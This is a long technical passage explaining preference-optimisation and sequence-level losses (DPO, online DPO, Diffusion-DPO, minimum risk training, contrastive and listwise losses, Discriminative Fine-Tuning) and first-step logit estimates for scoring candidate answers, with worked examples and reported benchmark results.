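Decoding takes place earlier, when someone collects the data. For a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and formed all six pairs from each set of four. These continuations are fixed texts by the time training starts. The loss is computed the same way whether a model or a person wrote them, though Rafailov and colleagues advise using the model that wrote them as the reference. They did not have that model for the dialogue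 data, so they trained a substitute on the preferred replies.

DPO needs only two responses per prompt, because Z(x) cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Z(x) also cancels for a ranking of several responses, but DPO does not require one.

The reference model needs no gradient either. Its parameters stay frozen, and it enters the loss only through the difference between log p_ref(B | x) and log p_ref(A | x). In the example that difference is −0.5, so the loss simplifies to

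−log σ(0.1 × [log p_θ(B | x) − log p_θ(A | x) + 0.5])

A program could compute this one number for every pair before training and then remove the reference model from memory.

### DPO as an example of selection without decoding

Ma and colleagues cite the DPO paper as an example of work that selects candidates without decoding in order to train on outcomes. The citation is loosely fair, because DPO trains on preferences between complete responses and its loss involves no decoding.

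Their formal definition is narrower and does not cover DPO. They define selection without decoding as a function that takes the logits of the first output step and returns a probability for each candidate. DPO uses the logits at every position of a response, but the first output step produces only the logits for the first token.

DPO also does not require the model to select a response, because the data already specifies which of the two is preferred. The model only has to assign a log-probability to each. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, introduce preference optimisation as a task in which the model has to pick candidates from a pool as its predictions. The accuracy figures they report for their estimates therefore do not indicate how good the scores inside DPO are.

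### Pairs sampled from the model

The original method uses the same pairs throughout training, so the model's responses become less like those in the pairs as it changes. Online DPO replaces the pairs during training. In Kim and colleagues' version, each round uses the current model as the new reference, minimises the DPO loss on the current pairs, and then generates new pairs with the updated model for the next round. The labelled responses are then closer to what the model currently writes, and may include good responses that were missing from the original data.

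The model's parameters now influence the loss in two ways. They determine the log-probability of each response in a pair, and they also determine which pairs the program is likely to sample. Within a round, online DPO treats the sampled pairs as given text and differentiates only the log-probabilities. If q_θ is the probability that the model produces a particular pair, the full derivative of the average loss is

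average of [∇ loss] + average of [loss × ∇ log q_θ]

and online DPO omits the second term.

At the start of a round, this omission does not change the average gradient, provided that the current model sampled the pairs. The model and the reference are identical at that point, so every pair has the same loss, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, whatever its label. The second term is therefore ln 2 times the average of ∇ log q_θ, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The term starts to matter as the model moves away from the reference and the losses differ between pairs.

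Including this term would not obviously help. It would lower the average loss by making the model more likely to write pairs it already orders correctly and with confidence. A model could do this by writing one good reply and one absurd one for each prompt, but the purpose of the comparison is to improve the replies. Because online DPO ignores the term, it is not gradient descent on a single fixed loss. Each round has its own loss, and a falling loss within one round does not by itself show that the next round's samples will be better.

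Fresh samples also solve only part of the coverage problem. A response that the current model gives negligible probability will almost never appear in a pair, however good it is. Kim and colleagues prove that a gradient step does not change the probability of a response that appears in no pair, if we ignore how updating one response affects another.

### Models without an exact log-probability

The assumption that a response has a differentiable log-probability is hardest to meet for diffusion models. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually over many steps. Many different sequences of intermediate images can end in the same picture, and the picture's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. That sum depends smoothly on the model's parameters, but computing it exactly is infeasible.

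Text has the same problem if the model can fill in masked positions in any order. Suppose a model writes a two-token answer by choosing one of the two orders at random. It produces a given answer with probability 0.04 if it fills the left position first and 0.01 if it fills the right one first. The probability of the answer is the average, 0.025, and its logarithm is −3.69. With twenty tokens there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, too many to average over one by one.

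A program can instead sample an order and take the logarithm of the probability along it. Here the result is −3.22 or −4.61, with an average of −3.91. This is below the true value of −3.69 because the average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Taking more samples reduces the variance, which comes from the spread between −3.22 and −4.61, but does not remove the bias of 0.22. DPO combines four such numbers by subtraction, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, so the estimated implicit reward can be too high or too low.

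Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation for image models that Jiang and colleagues use as their baseline, bounds the loss instead. It compares complete paths from noise to image, for which the log-probability ratio is a sum over steps. Evaluating every step for every training pair would take too much computation, so the program draws one step at random, multiplies its contribution by the number of steps, and applies the log-sigmoid to the result. Because −log σ is convex, the average of its values is at least its value at the average, so the average of these one-step losses is an upper bound on the loss for the whole path.

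A path with two steps shows what this does. Suppose that, with β included, one step contributes 1.5 to the difference in implicit reward and the other −0.5, for a total of 1.0:

| | Input to the log-sigmoid | Loss | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| First step drawn | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Second step drawn | −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| Average over the two draws | 1.0 | 0.681 | 0.389 |

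The input to the log-sigmoid is correct on average, but the average loss is more than twice the loss for the whole path. The weights also differ, so the bound has a different gradient. A single draw is also very noisy, giving a loss of either 0.049 or 1.313. Averaging several steps before applying the log-sigmoid would reduce both the noise and the gap, but would take more computation. If both steps contributed 0.5, there would be no noise and no gap. Autoregressive DPO similarly moves its sum outside the log-sigmoid, but does so as a modelling choice, since the exact sum is available.

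Diffusion-DPO makes a further approximation. To evaluate a step, the program needs intermediate images that lead to the given picture. Sampling them from the model's own denoising process is impractical, so the program adds noise to the finished picture instead. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* that these noised pictures do not reflect the path the model would have taken to produce the image. Drawing more steps does not correct this mismatch, and with this substitution Jensen's inequality no longer guarantees that the training loss is an upper bound.

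One remedy for the mismatch is to take the training targets from denoising models, for example one trained on preferred images and another on rejected ones. In controlled comparisons, these targets produced images that matched the prompt better and had higher visual quality than those produced with the usual targets. This suggests that the mismatch does some harm, but the new targets also add information from two additional models, so the improvement does not measure the effect of the mismatch alone.

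Jiang and colleagues tested Diffusion-DPO on points in a plane, which are easy to plot. They trained a small network on eight clusters of points, labelled four clusters as preferred, and fine-tuned on random pairs. The fine-tuned models missed the ideal distribution, and with longer training they collapsed onto part of it. The bound may have contributed, but so may DPO itself. Every label in this test favours the same clusters, and when the label on a pair always favours the same point, the loss keeps falling as that point becomes more probable relative to the other. This happens even when both probabilities are computed exactly.

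## Training on the scores of a whole pool

DPO compares two responses to each prompt, but many tasks supply more. A translation system can sample a hundred translations of one sentence, and a program can measure the error in each by comparing it with a human reference translation. To train on all hundred at once, the program gives every candidate a probability instead of picking one, then computes the average error weighted by those probabilities.

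### Expected cost and its gradient

Let s_i be the score of candidate i, here its sequence log-probability, and let c_i be its cost, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A softmax over the scores gives each candidate a probability:

q_i = exp(α s_i) / Σ_j exp(α s_j)

The number α sets how strongly q favours the highest score. With α = 1, q gives the shares within the pool from the three-candidate example. The loss is the expected cost, Σ_i q_i c_i.

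As with the average loss over random draws, the costs are constants and need no derivative. Raising s_k raises q_k at the rate α q_k (1 − q_k) and lowers every other q_i at the rate α q_i q_k. Multiplying each rate by the matching cost and adding up gives α q_k (c_k − c̄), where c̄ is the expected cost. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the parameters:

∇ loss = α Σ_i q_i (c_i − c̄) ∇s_i

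Each ∇s_i is the gradient of a given text's log-probability and can be computed with teacher forcing. Gradient descent raises the scores of candidates with below-average loss and lowers the scores of those with above-average loss.

In the example, let B earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed, so training now moves up the gradient. The expected reward is B's share, 0.348. With α = 1, its derivatives are −0.200 for A's score, +0.227 for B's and −0.027 for C's. A and C earn the same reward, but training lowers A's score more because A has the larger share. The three derivatives add up to zero because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

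A very large α would block the gradient again, because q approaches the one-hot vector of the argmax as α grows. At α = 10 the derivative for B's score is 0.067, and at α = 100 it is about 2 × 10^−20.

### Minimum risk training in translation

Researchers in statistical machine translation trained on expected loss before the field adopted neural networks. Shen, Cheng and colleagues applied the method to neural models in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015). They started from a model trained on the next-token loss, sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence, removed duplicates and added the reference translation. The loss for each translation was minus its BLEU score, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

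They set α to 0.005. A value of 0.1 lowered translation quality dramatically, and 0.0001 also worked less well. α has to be small because sequence log-probabilities can differ widely. If two translations have log-probabilities of −20 and −40, α = 1 gives one about 485 million times the weight of the other, so the pool effectively contains a single candidate. With α = 0.005, the ratio is 1.1.

On five Chinese–English test sets, minimum risk training scored 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU points higher than training with the next-token loss. The gains were smaller for English–French (from 29.9 to 31.3 BLEU) and English–German (from 16.5 to 18.0). Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system produced each one. They preferred the minimum-risk version in about 54% of cases and the next-token version in about 23%.

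*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared seven losses on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. Two use only the tokens of the reference. The other five use a pool of 16 candidates and were each combined with a token-level loss. The scores are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.10.

| Loss | BLEU |
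|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 31.78 |
| Next-token loss with label smoothing | 32.23 |
| Margin between the top-scoring candidate and the best one | 32.55 |
| Margin between every candidate and the best one | 32.59 |
| Negative log of the best candidate's share | 32.68 |
| The same, with costs added to the scores | 32.71 |
| Expected cost | 32.84 |

Label smoothing makes the model less confident by giving every token in the vocabulary a little of the target probability. The best candidate is the one in the pool with the highest BLEU score. Expected cost came first, but the five pool losses were within 0.29 points of each other, so using a pool mattered more than the choice of loss.

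The gain over label smoothing was 0.61 points, much smaller than the gains for Chinese–English. On a larger English–French set, training on the expected cost added 0.37 points to a model that scored 40.58, while Shen and colleagues had added 1.4 points to one that scored 29.9. A stronger starting model probably has less room to improve, although the two groups also used different networks and different amounts of data.

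The choice of cost function also matters. When Shen and colleagues trained a model on an edit-based error rate, it did slightly worse on that measure than a model trained on BLEU. In *MLE-Guided Parameter Search for Task Loss Minimization in Neural Sequence Modeling*, Welleck and Cho (2020) had GPT-2 continue Wikipedia articles. With one of their two cost functions, minimum risk training cut the proportion of continuations that never ended from 34.4% to 1.3%. But the average length also fell from 228 tokens to 17, compared with 108 for the human continuations.

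### Minimum risk training in 2026

Two papers from 2026 apply the method to outputs with a strict format, where one wrong token can spoil the whole result. *COMO* (Lyu and Ke, 2026) trains a model to convert drawings of molecules into a text notation. For each image, it samples 32 candidates and computes a reward based on chemical validity, similarity to the correct molecule, and whether the match is exact. The reward needs only the correct molecule, so it can be computed even for the drawings that lack the atom coordinates needed for the model's next-token loss.

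Lyu and Ke alternated the expected-cost loss with the next-token loss. Exact matches rose from 71.0% with the next-token loss alone to 89.1% on a set of Japanese patent images, and from 75.8% to 88.2% on images from chemistry journals. None of the ten benchmarks fell by more than 0.3 points. Each epoch took about three times as long, and Lyu and Ke trained each configuration only once.

They attribute the gain to the loss rather than to the 83,000 extra molecules, because a control model trained on the same molecules with the next-token loss reached only 72.6% on the patent images. However, the control used clean computer drawings of these molecules, whereas minimum risk training used the original real-world images. The comparison therefore shows the combined benefit of the loss and the real images. Being able to use such images is an advantage of an outcome-level cost, but how much the loss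 contributed on its own remains unknown.

*Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (Phan, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to convert power-outage reports in various formats into a standard XML format. The error measure is one minus BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 1), and the data consist of 1,000 pairs of reports. Overall accuracy rose from 16.2% to 69.0%. Most of the gain came from the XML tags, where accuracy rose from 3.6% to 87.2%, while accuracy on the text inside them rose from 28.9% to 50.7%.

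Phan and colleagues compare their model only with the untuned one. Ordinary fine-tuning with the next-token loss on the same 1,000 pairs would also teach the model which tags to use, perhaps just as well. Phan and colleagues do not say which reports they kept for testing. Their result shows that minimum risk training can run on a 7-billion-parameter model with a single consumer graphics card, but not that it works better than the next-token loss.

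### Contrastive and listwise losses

Expected cost requires a number for every candidate. A contrastive loss requires only a division of the pool into positives, which should gain probability, and negatives:

loss = −log ( Σ_positives exp(s_i) / Σ_all exp(s_j) )

The loss is the negative logarithm of the positives' share of the pool. If B is the only positive, the loss is −log 0.348, or 1.055. Edunov and colleagues computed a loss of this form from the best candidate's share, with scores averaged per token.

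With one positive and a reward of 1 or 0, the contrastive gradient points in the same direction as the expected-reward gradient but is 1/q_B times as large (2.9 times in the example). If B's share were 0.001, the derivative for B's score would be 0.001 under expected reward and 0.999 under the contrastive loss. The contrastive gradient is therefore largest on prompts where the positive has almost no share, which helps if the label is right but does harm if it is wrong.

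Several positives share the upward push in proportion to their current probabilities. If B and C are both positive, B's score gets a push of +0.469 and C's only +0.105. The loss depends only on the positives' combined probability, so it can approach zero while C remains improbable. This loss suits a question with several acceptable answers, but not a case where the model should find all of a patient's diagnoses.

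A ranking of the pool contains more information. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks: the best candidate from the whole pool, the next best from those that remain, and so on. For the ranking B, A, C, the probability is

exp(s_B) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)] × exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_C)]

which is 0.348 × 0.881, or 0.307. The listwise loss is the negative logarithm of this number, 1.182. The inventors of DPO also derived a version for rankings, in which the implicit reward takes the place of s. At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so each of the six possible rankings of three candidates has probability 1/6.

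The table shows the push that each objective gives to the three scores:

| Objective | Labels needed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, α = 1 | A reward for each candidate | −0.200 | +0.227 | −0.027 |
| Contrastive | The positives | −0.574 | +0.652 | −0.078 |
| Plackett–Luce | The order B, A, C | −0.455 | +0.652 | −0.197 |

The ranking places A above C, so the listwise loss lowers A's score less than the contrastive loss does and lowers C's score more. With only two candidates, the contrastive and listwise losses are identical, and both become the pairwise DPO loss when the scores are implicit rewards.

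### Discriminative Fine-Tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning data contain one good answer per prompt and no bad ones. Guo, Hong and colleagues' method, Discriminative Fine-Tuning, adds bad answers by sampling them from the model before training (*Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, ICML 2025). The pool is in principle every possible text, and the loss is −τ times the logarithm of the good answer's softmax probability over the pool, with scores divided by a temperature τ.

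If the score is the sequence log-probability and τ = 1, the denominator is the sum of the model's probabilities for all texts, which is one. The loss is then the ordinary next-token loss, so negatives affect it only with a different temperature or a different score, such as the average log-probability per token.

The sum over all texts has too many terms to compute, so Guo and colleagues estimate it from a few samples, dividing each term by the probability of drawing that sample. The gradient divides by this sum, and dividing by a noisy estimate introduces bias, which they reduce by keeping a running average of the estimate for each prompt. Their variant that needs less compute uses the average log-probability per token and a fixed set of sampled answers. Its denominator leaves out the good answer, so the total weight on the negatives does not shrink as the good answer's score rises above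 theirs, whereas the weight in DPO shrinks.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of 61,000 prompts. They replaced the rejected answers with negatives sampled using an instruction such as "You are an unhelpful assistant." The average over seven benchmarks was 61.79 for ordinary fine-tuning, 62.84 for Discriminative Fine-Tuning and 62.56 for the variant that needs less compute. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO on the full preference pairs averaged 62.98 and also scored higher than both Discriminative Fine-Tuning methods on AlpacaEval 2.

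A method that applies the pairwise DPO loss to the same self-generated negatives averaged only 57.80, mainly because its accuracy at following verifiable instructions fell from 49.7% to 23.1%. The form of the loss therefore made a large difference here, unlike in the translation experiments. The method does not need preference pairs as input, but it still benefited from preference labels in this test, because they were used to choose which answer in each pair to keep.

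Nobody labels the negatives, so if the model happens to write a correct answer, training penalises it like any other negative. The instruction to be unhelpful makes correct answers less likely but does not rule them out.

### Relative scores and absolute probabilities

The expected cost, the contrastive loss and the Plackett–Luce loss depend only on differences between scores, as the DPO loss does. If training lowers all three scores in the example by 10, none of these losses changes, but the probability that the model writes B falls from 1.1% to about 0.00005%.

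Edunov and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. Adding the reference translation to the pool could make training unstable because the model learned to give nearly everything a low probability and the reference a slightly higher one. They left the reference out and used the best sampled candidate as the positive instead. Shen and colleagues included the reference and still made large gains, so including it does not always cause this failure.

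A next-token loss on the reference counteracts the drift because it depends on an absolute probability. With pools of five, Edunov and colleagues scored 32.21 with the token-level loss alone, 32.45 with the expected cost alone and 32.85 with a weighted sum of both. Lyu and Ke found that alternating the two losses beat running them one after the other by up to 8.4 points on the journal images, but their alternating schedule included 25 epochs of minimum risk training instead of 6, which may explain part of the difference.

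### The composition of the pool

Whether a candidate's score rises or falls depends on the rest of the pool. If C in the example has a reward of 0.5 for a partly correct answer, the expected reward is 0.387, so C is above average and its score gets a push of +0.009. If the program had not sampled A, the pool would contain only B and C, with an expected reward of 0.909. C would then be below average and get a push of −0.075, even though its text and reward are the same.

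The method of generating candidates and the size of the pool also affect the result. Edunov and colleagues compared sampling with beam search, which keeps several high-probability partial texts at each step and extends them. Beam search gave better translations at every pool size they tried. Shen and colleagues found that larger pools helped, up to about 100 candidates. In Discriminative Fine-Tuning on UltraFeedback, two negatives per step worked better than one, but four worked worse than two, which Guo and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

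If all candidates in a pool have the same cost, c_i − c̄ is zero for each of them, and so is the expected-cost gradient. A contrastive loss is undefined if the pool contains no positive. An untrained model would generate only invalid molecules, and every reward would be zero, so Lyu and Ke first train with the next-token loss for several epochs.

### The step that produces the pool

The softmax makes the loss differentiable for a given pool, but when the model samples its own candidates, the sampling step is still discrete. The parameters affect which candidates enter the pool, but the gradient omits this effect, as it does for pairs in online DPO.

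Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that minimum risk training on sampled pools does not optimise the expected reward over everything the model could write. It can converge to parameters that are not even a local optimum of that expected reward.

The bias appears with pools of two. Suppose that A, B and C are the only possible responses, with probabilities equal to their shares, and that the program draws two at random with α = 1. If it draws the same response twice, the gradient is zero. Averaged over all draws, the pushes are −0.094 for A, +0.102 for B and −0.008 for C. The correct values are −0.200, +0.227 and −0.027. The average push is less than half as large as it should be, and its direction is also wrong, because A receives 92% of the downward push instead of 88%. A counts too heavily because its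 high probability makes the program draw it more often and also gives it more weight in the softmax.

The bias has not prevented good results. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) adapted a translation model to a new domain using only BLEU scores as rewards. With pools of five, the score rose from 20.35 to 27.08, while an unbiased estimator that used a single sample reached 22.62. The benefits of the pool method outweighed its bias in this setting, but the bias may still have done harm, since the method had five times as many samples per sentence to compensate. Fine-tuning on the reference translations gave 29.38.

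Sampling new pools throughout training is also slow. When Edunov and colleagues generated all candidates in advance, training ran 26 times as fast, but the BLEU score fell from 32.85 to 32.44. Fixed candidates become less useful as training continues, because the model soon learns to tell them apart and its new mistakes never enter the pool.

### Memory and computation

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the pass that produced each score. If the program keeps them for all candidates at once, memory grows with both the number of candidates and their length. Lyu and Ke allow 32 candidates of up to 500 tokens per image, or up to 16,000 tokens in total. They process 16 images at a time on each graphics card in minimum risk training, compared with 64 for the next-token loss. Shen and colleagues stopped at 100 candidates partly because 200 needed more memory for little gain.

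The form of the gradient lets a program save memory by taking more time. It can score all candidates without storing intermediate results, compute the weights α q_i (c_i − c̄), and then run the candidates through the model again one at a time, backpropagating each weighted score. Memory then depends on the longest candidate rather than the size of the pool, but every candidate goes through the model twice. For the 94,739 diagnosis codes, this would mean about 1.8 million candidate tokens per patient in every training step.

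## Estimating candidate scores from the first output step

Scoring the diagnosis codes exactly requires processing about 914,000 candidate tokens per patient. The logits at the first output step need only one pass over the patient's record, and they include a value for every token in the vocabulary, including every token used in the code descriptions. A program can look up these values and combine them into a rough score for each code without running the model again.

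### When exact scoring is expensive

The amount of computation that exact scoring needs depends on the number of candidates and their length. The last column gives the product of the two figures that Ma and colleagues report for each task.

| Task | Candidates | Average tokens per candidate | Candidate tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 1.52 | 8 |
| MMLU | 4 | 6.72 | 27 |
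| Laboratory orders | 1,622 | 5.25 | 8,500 |
| Prescriptions | 24,785 | 2.30 | 57,000 |
| Procedures | 85,257 | 9.37 | 799,000 |
| Diagnoses | 94,739 | 9.65 | 914,000 |

A program can reduce computation by processing the prompt once and reusing the stored results for every candidate. Descriptions that begin with the same words can also share some of the work. Many tokens must still be processed separately, and training repeats this at every step.

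Exact scoring covers about 27 candidate tokens for an MMLU question, and DPO scores only two responses per prompt. Estimating scores from the first output step therefore saves the most computation when there are many candidates.

### Five ways to combine the logits

Ma and colleagues define five estimates. Each turns the first-step logits of some or all of a candidate's tokens into one score. A softmax over these scores then gives each candidate in the pool a weight.

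Suppose the first-step logits are 3 for "dog", 1 for "bites" and 2 for "man", and each word is one token. The table gives the scores of two candidates.

| Estimate | Score | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Logit of the first token | 3 | 2 |
| Last token | Logit of the last token | 2 | 3 |
| Average | Mean logit of all tokens | 2 | 2 |
| Sampled average | Mean logit of every other token | 2.5 | 2.5 |
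| Sum | Total of all logits | 6 | 6 |

The sampled average involves no random sampling. Ma and colleagues added it for the long descriptions in the clinical tasks.

The average and the sum give the two candidates the same score whatever the logits are, because both candidates contain the same words. The sampled average also gives them equal scores here, since it skips "bites" in both. First-token and last-token scores differ between the candidates, but they rank them in opposite orders.

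Exact scoring by teacher forcing can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". For "dog bites man", it scores "dog" using the logits after the prompt, "bites" using those after "dog", and "man" using those after "dog bites". First-step estimates use the logits after the prompt for all three words. *JET* (2026) applies teacher forcing to the quoted text of each answer.

In practice the two candidates may not tie exactly. Many models have separate tokens for a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space, so the scores could differ slightly for reasons unrelated to who bit whom.

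### Words that depend on earlier words

Ignoring earlier tokens also distorts a candidate's score when no other candidate has the same tokens in a different order. For example, "mellitus" might have a probability of one in a million (log-probability −13.8) as the first word of a response, but 0.99 (log-probability −0.01) after "diabetes". The average and the sum both use −13.8, so they penalise the diagnosis "diabetes mellitus" for a word that the model would almost certainly write after "diabetes".

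The first-token estimate has no such error, because nothing precedes the first token, and it is exactly the first term of the sequence log-probability. But candidates that start with the same token get the same score, because that token's probability covers every response that starts with it. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, 94,739 codes could have at most 50,257 different first-token scores, and in practice far fewer, since medical descriptions often start with the same words.

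### The length term in the sum

A raw logit differs from a log-probability by a constant. If z(v) is the first-step logit of token v, then

log p(v) = z(v) − log Z, where Z = Σ_w exp(z(w))

For a candidate with tokens c_1 to c_T, this gives

sum of logits = Σ_k log p(c_k) + T log Z

average of logits = (1/T) Σ_k log p(c_k) + log Z

If a candidate's score is an average over its tokens, log Z is the same for every candidate and cancels in the softmax over the pool. If the score is a sum, log Z is multiplied by the candidate's length T, so it cancels only between candidates of equal length.

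Adding the same number to every logit leaves all next-token probabilities unchanged, but it adds T times that number to the summed logits of a candidate with T tokens. Suppose "yes" is one token with a logit of 4, and "not at all" is three tokens with logits of 2 each. The sums are 4 and 6, so "not at all" scores higher. If every logit were 5 lower, the model would write the same text, but the sums would be −1 and −9, and "yes" would score higher. The average logit is 2 higher for "yes" in both cases.

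Summing first-step log-probabilities instead of raw logits would remove the arbitrary term. Longer candidates would then tend to score lower, as they do under the exact sequence log-probability.

### Accuracy on multiple-choice questions

Ma and colleagues tested the estimates on the five multiple-choice sets and on four clinical tasks. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, each before and after instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good responses), and Flan-T5 XL, an instruction-tuned model with a separate encoder for the input. They compared the estimates with full decoding but did not test exact sequence log-probabilities, so their results do not separate the shortcut's error from the limits of scoring by probability.

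The table gives the accuracy on CommonsenseQA in per cent, where random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Decoding | First token | Last token | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31.8 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 35.1 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 70.7 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.6 | 48.4 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.1 | 46.8 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 47.7 |
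| Flan-T5 XL | 97.5 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 57.4 | 50.6 |

With the original Llama 3, the first-token estimate scored 40.94%, against 31.83% for decoding. With the instruction-tuned version, it scored 32.36%, against 70.70% for decoding. Most of this reversal comes from the improvement in decoding. Models without instruction tuning often fail to answer in a usable form. When asked where Sammy should go to find people, for example, Mistral 7B wrote what looks like a fragment of a school exercise. Its first-step logits still favoured the right option more often than chance.

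Flan-T5's 97.5% may overstate its ability, because Ma and colleagues used the training portion of CommonsenseQA, which Flan-T5 may have seen during its own training.

On harder questions the estimates contained little information. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, their accuracy ranged from 26% to 33% across all five models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with the same guessing rate, it ranged from 20.5% to 26.6%. Ma and colleagues describe the estimates as a reasonable initial guess on challenging sets such as GPQA, because their accuracy was not far below that of decoding. But decoding scored only 25% to 30% on GPQA, so the gap was small mainly because neither method could answer the questions.

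A retrieval model that does no reasoning and picks the option whose text is closest to the question scored 32.1% on CommonsenseQA, 27.2% on MMLU and 39.8% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The first-token estimate from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 was no better overall, scoring 32.4%, 27.0% and 37.6%.

Differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap between the estimates and decoding. According to one appendix of the paper, both methods received identical prompts with all the options. But in the table of prompt formats, only the decoding prompts include the options, and the estimates use them only to look up logits. If the table is right, the models could compare the options only when decoding.

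### Recall on clinical decisions

For the clinical tasks, full decoding meant that the model wrote its decisions as free text without seeing the list of codes. An estimate, by contrast, scored every code in the pool, and the program returned the 20 highest. Each task covered just over 1,000 hospital admissions. Ma and colleagues report recall, the share of the correct codes that a method found. For diagnoses, the results in per cent were:

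| Model | Decoding | First token | Last token | Average | Sampled average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 34.9 | 15.7 | 11.1 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 57.8 | 16.6 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 55.7 | 51.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 12.0 | 24.9 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63.8 | 16.1 | 26.4 | 39.7 | 46.9 | 28.6 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 10.2 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 47.8 |

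The largest gain over decoding, 37.53 points for Flan-T5 with the sum, is also the least fair comparison in the table. In Ma and colleagues' sample output, Flan-T5 wrote a single diagnosis, "Lung adenocarcinoma", although the prompt asked for as many as possible. Recall does not penalise wrong answers, so a method that always returns 20 codes has a large advantage over a model that stops after one.

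Four different estimates came first across the five models. The first-token estimate never did, which is consistent with its inability to separate descriptions that begin the same way. Instruction tuning raised Llama 3's last-token recall on diagnoses from 11.1% to 52.9%. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that tuning makes little difference to the estimates therefore does not hold for diagnoses, though it is roughly true for Mistral on CommonsenseQA.

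Results on the other clinical tasks varied even more. On laboratory orders, the sampled average raised recall for the original Mistral from 18.2% to 47.4%. On procedures, decoding with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 found 27.0% of the correct codes, while every estimate found about 1% or less. Anyone using an estimate would therefore have to test it on the particular model and task.

The speed advantage was more consistent. With Mistral 7B, decoding diagnoses took 424 seconds per patient, while estimating their scores took 7 to 19 seconds. The estimates were at least 20 and up to 58 times as fast as decoding across the four clinical tasks, and about 3 to 32 times as fast on the multiple-choice sets. Ma and colleagues did not time exact scoring, which would differ in speed from the estimates.

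### Position, wording and length

The logits can also be taken from later output steps. Ma and colleagues let the instruction-tuned Llama 3 write part of its answer to the diagnosis task, then applied the estimates to the logits at the next step. Recall fell sharply after the first step and began to recover around the tenth. In between, the model was writing a stock phrase that began "Based on the provided information". Although the first token was the same for every patient, the logits of much less probable tokens at that step gave the most useful ranking of the diagnoses.

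This also means a candidate's share of the pool can be high while its tokens have almost no chance of appearing. Suppose "Based" has a probability of 0.999 and the opening words of all the diagnoses share the remaining 0.001. Training could then raise the correct diagnosis from 35% to 90% of the pool without visibly changing what the model writes first.

On the college mathematics questions in MMLU, asking the model to reason step by step slightly improved all five estimates when the program used the logits from before the reasoning. When it used the logits from just before the final answer, four estimates were worse than without reasoning and the fifth was unchanged. A possible reason is that the estimates use the wording of the options, while a model that has finished reasoning may be about to write an option's letter. This subject has only 100 test questions, so each percentage point represents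 one question.

In about 80% of test cases, the estimates were more accurate without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking. Using only the words that GPT-4o selected as most informative in each diagnosis lowered recall for most estimates.

On MMLU, the estimates became less accurate as the average option grew longer, as would be expected if ignoring earlier tokens adds error with each additional token. But accuracy stayed roughly constant with length on CommonsenseQA and BIG-Bench, and the four clinical tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. The evidence for a general length effect is therefore weak.

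### Letters and written answers

For multiple-choice questions, a simpler way to use the first step is to list the options in the prompt under the letters A to D and compare the first-step probabilities of the four letters. Each candidate is then one token, so the score leaves out no later tokens. However, the model may not begin its answer with a letter.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the answer the same model then wrote. On MMLU, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. Refusals explain part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused to answer every moral-scenario question in MMLU, but its letter probabilities still produced a choice for each.

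One of their prompts included a sample question with the answer C. Llama 2 70B's first-step choice was then C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly. The first-step choice reflected the format of the example rather than the model's answer.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), measured how much answers varied when the options changed order. For Gemma 7B, where the letter and text answers differed 56.8% of the time, the text answers were much more stable than the letter answers. For Mistral 7B, where they differed 10.2% of the time, the two were equally stable. Some models also put the letter later in the output, with Gemma usually starting with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space. Taking the logits from the later position helped only slightly.

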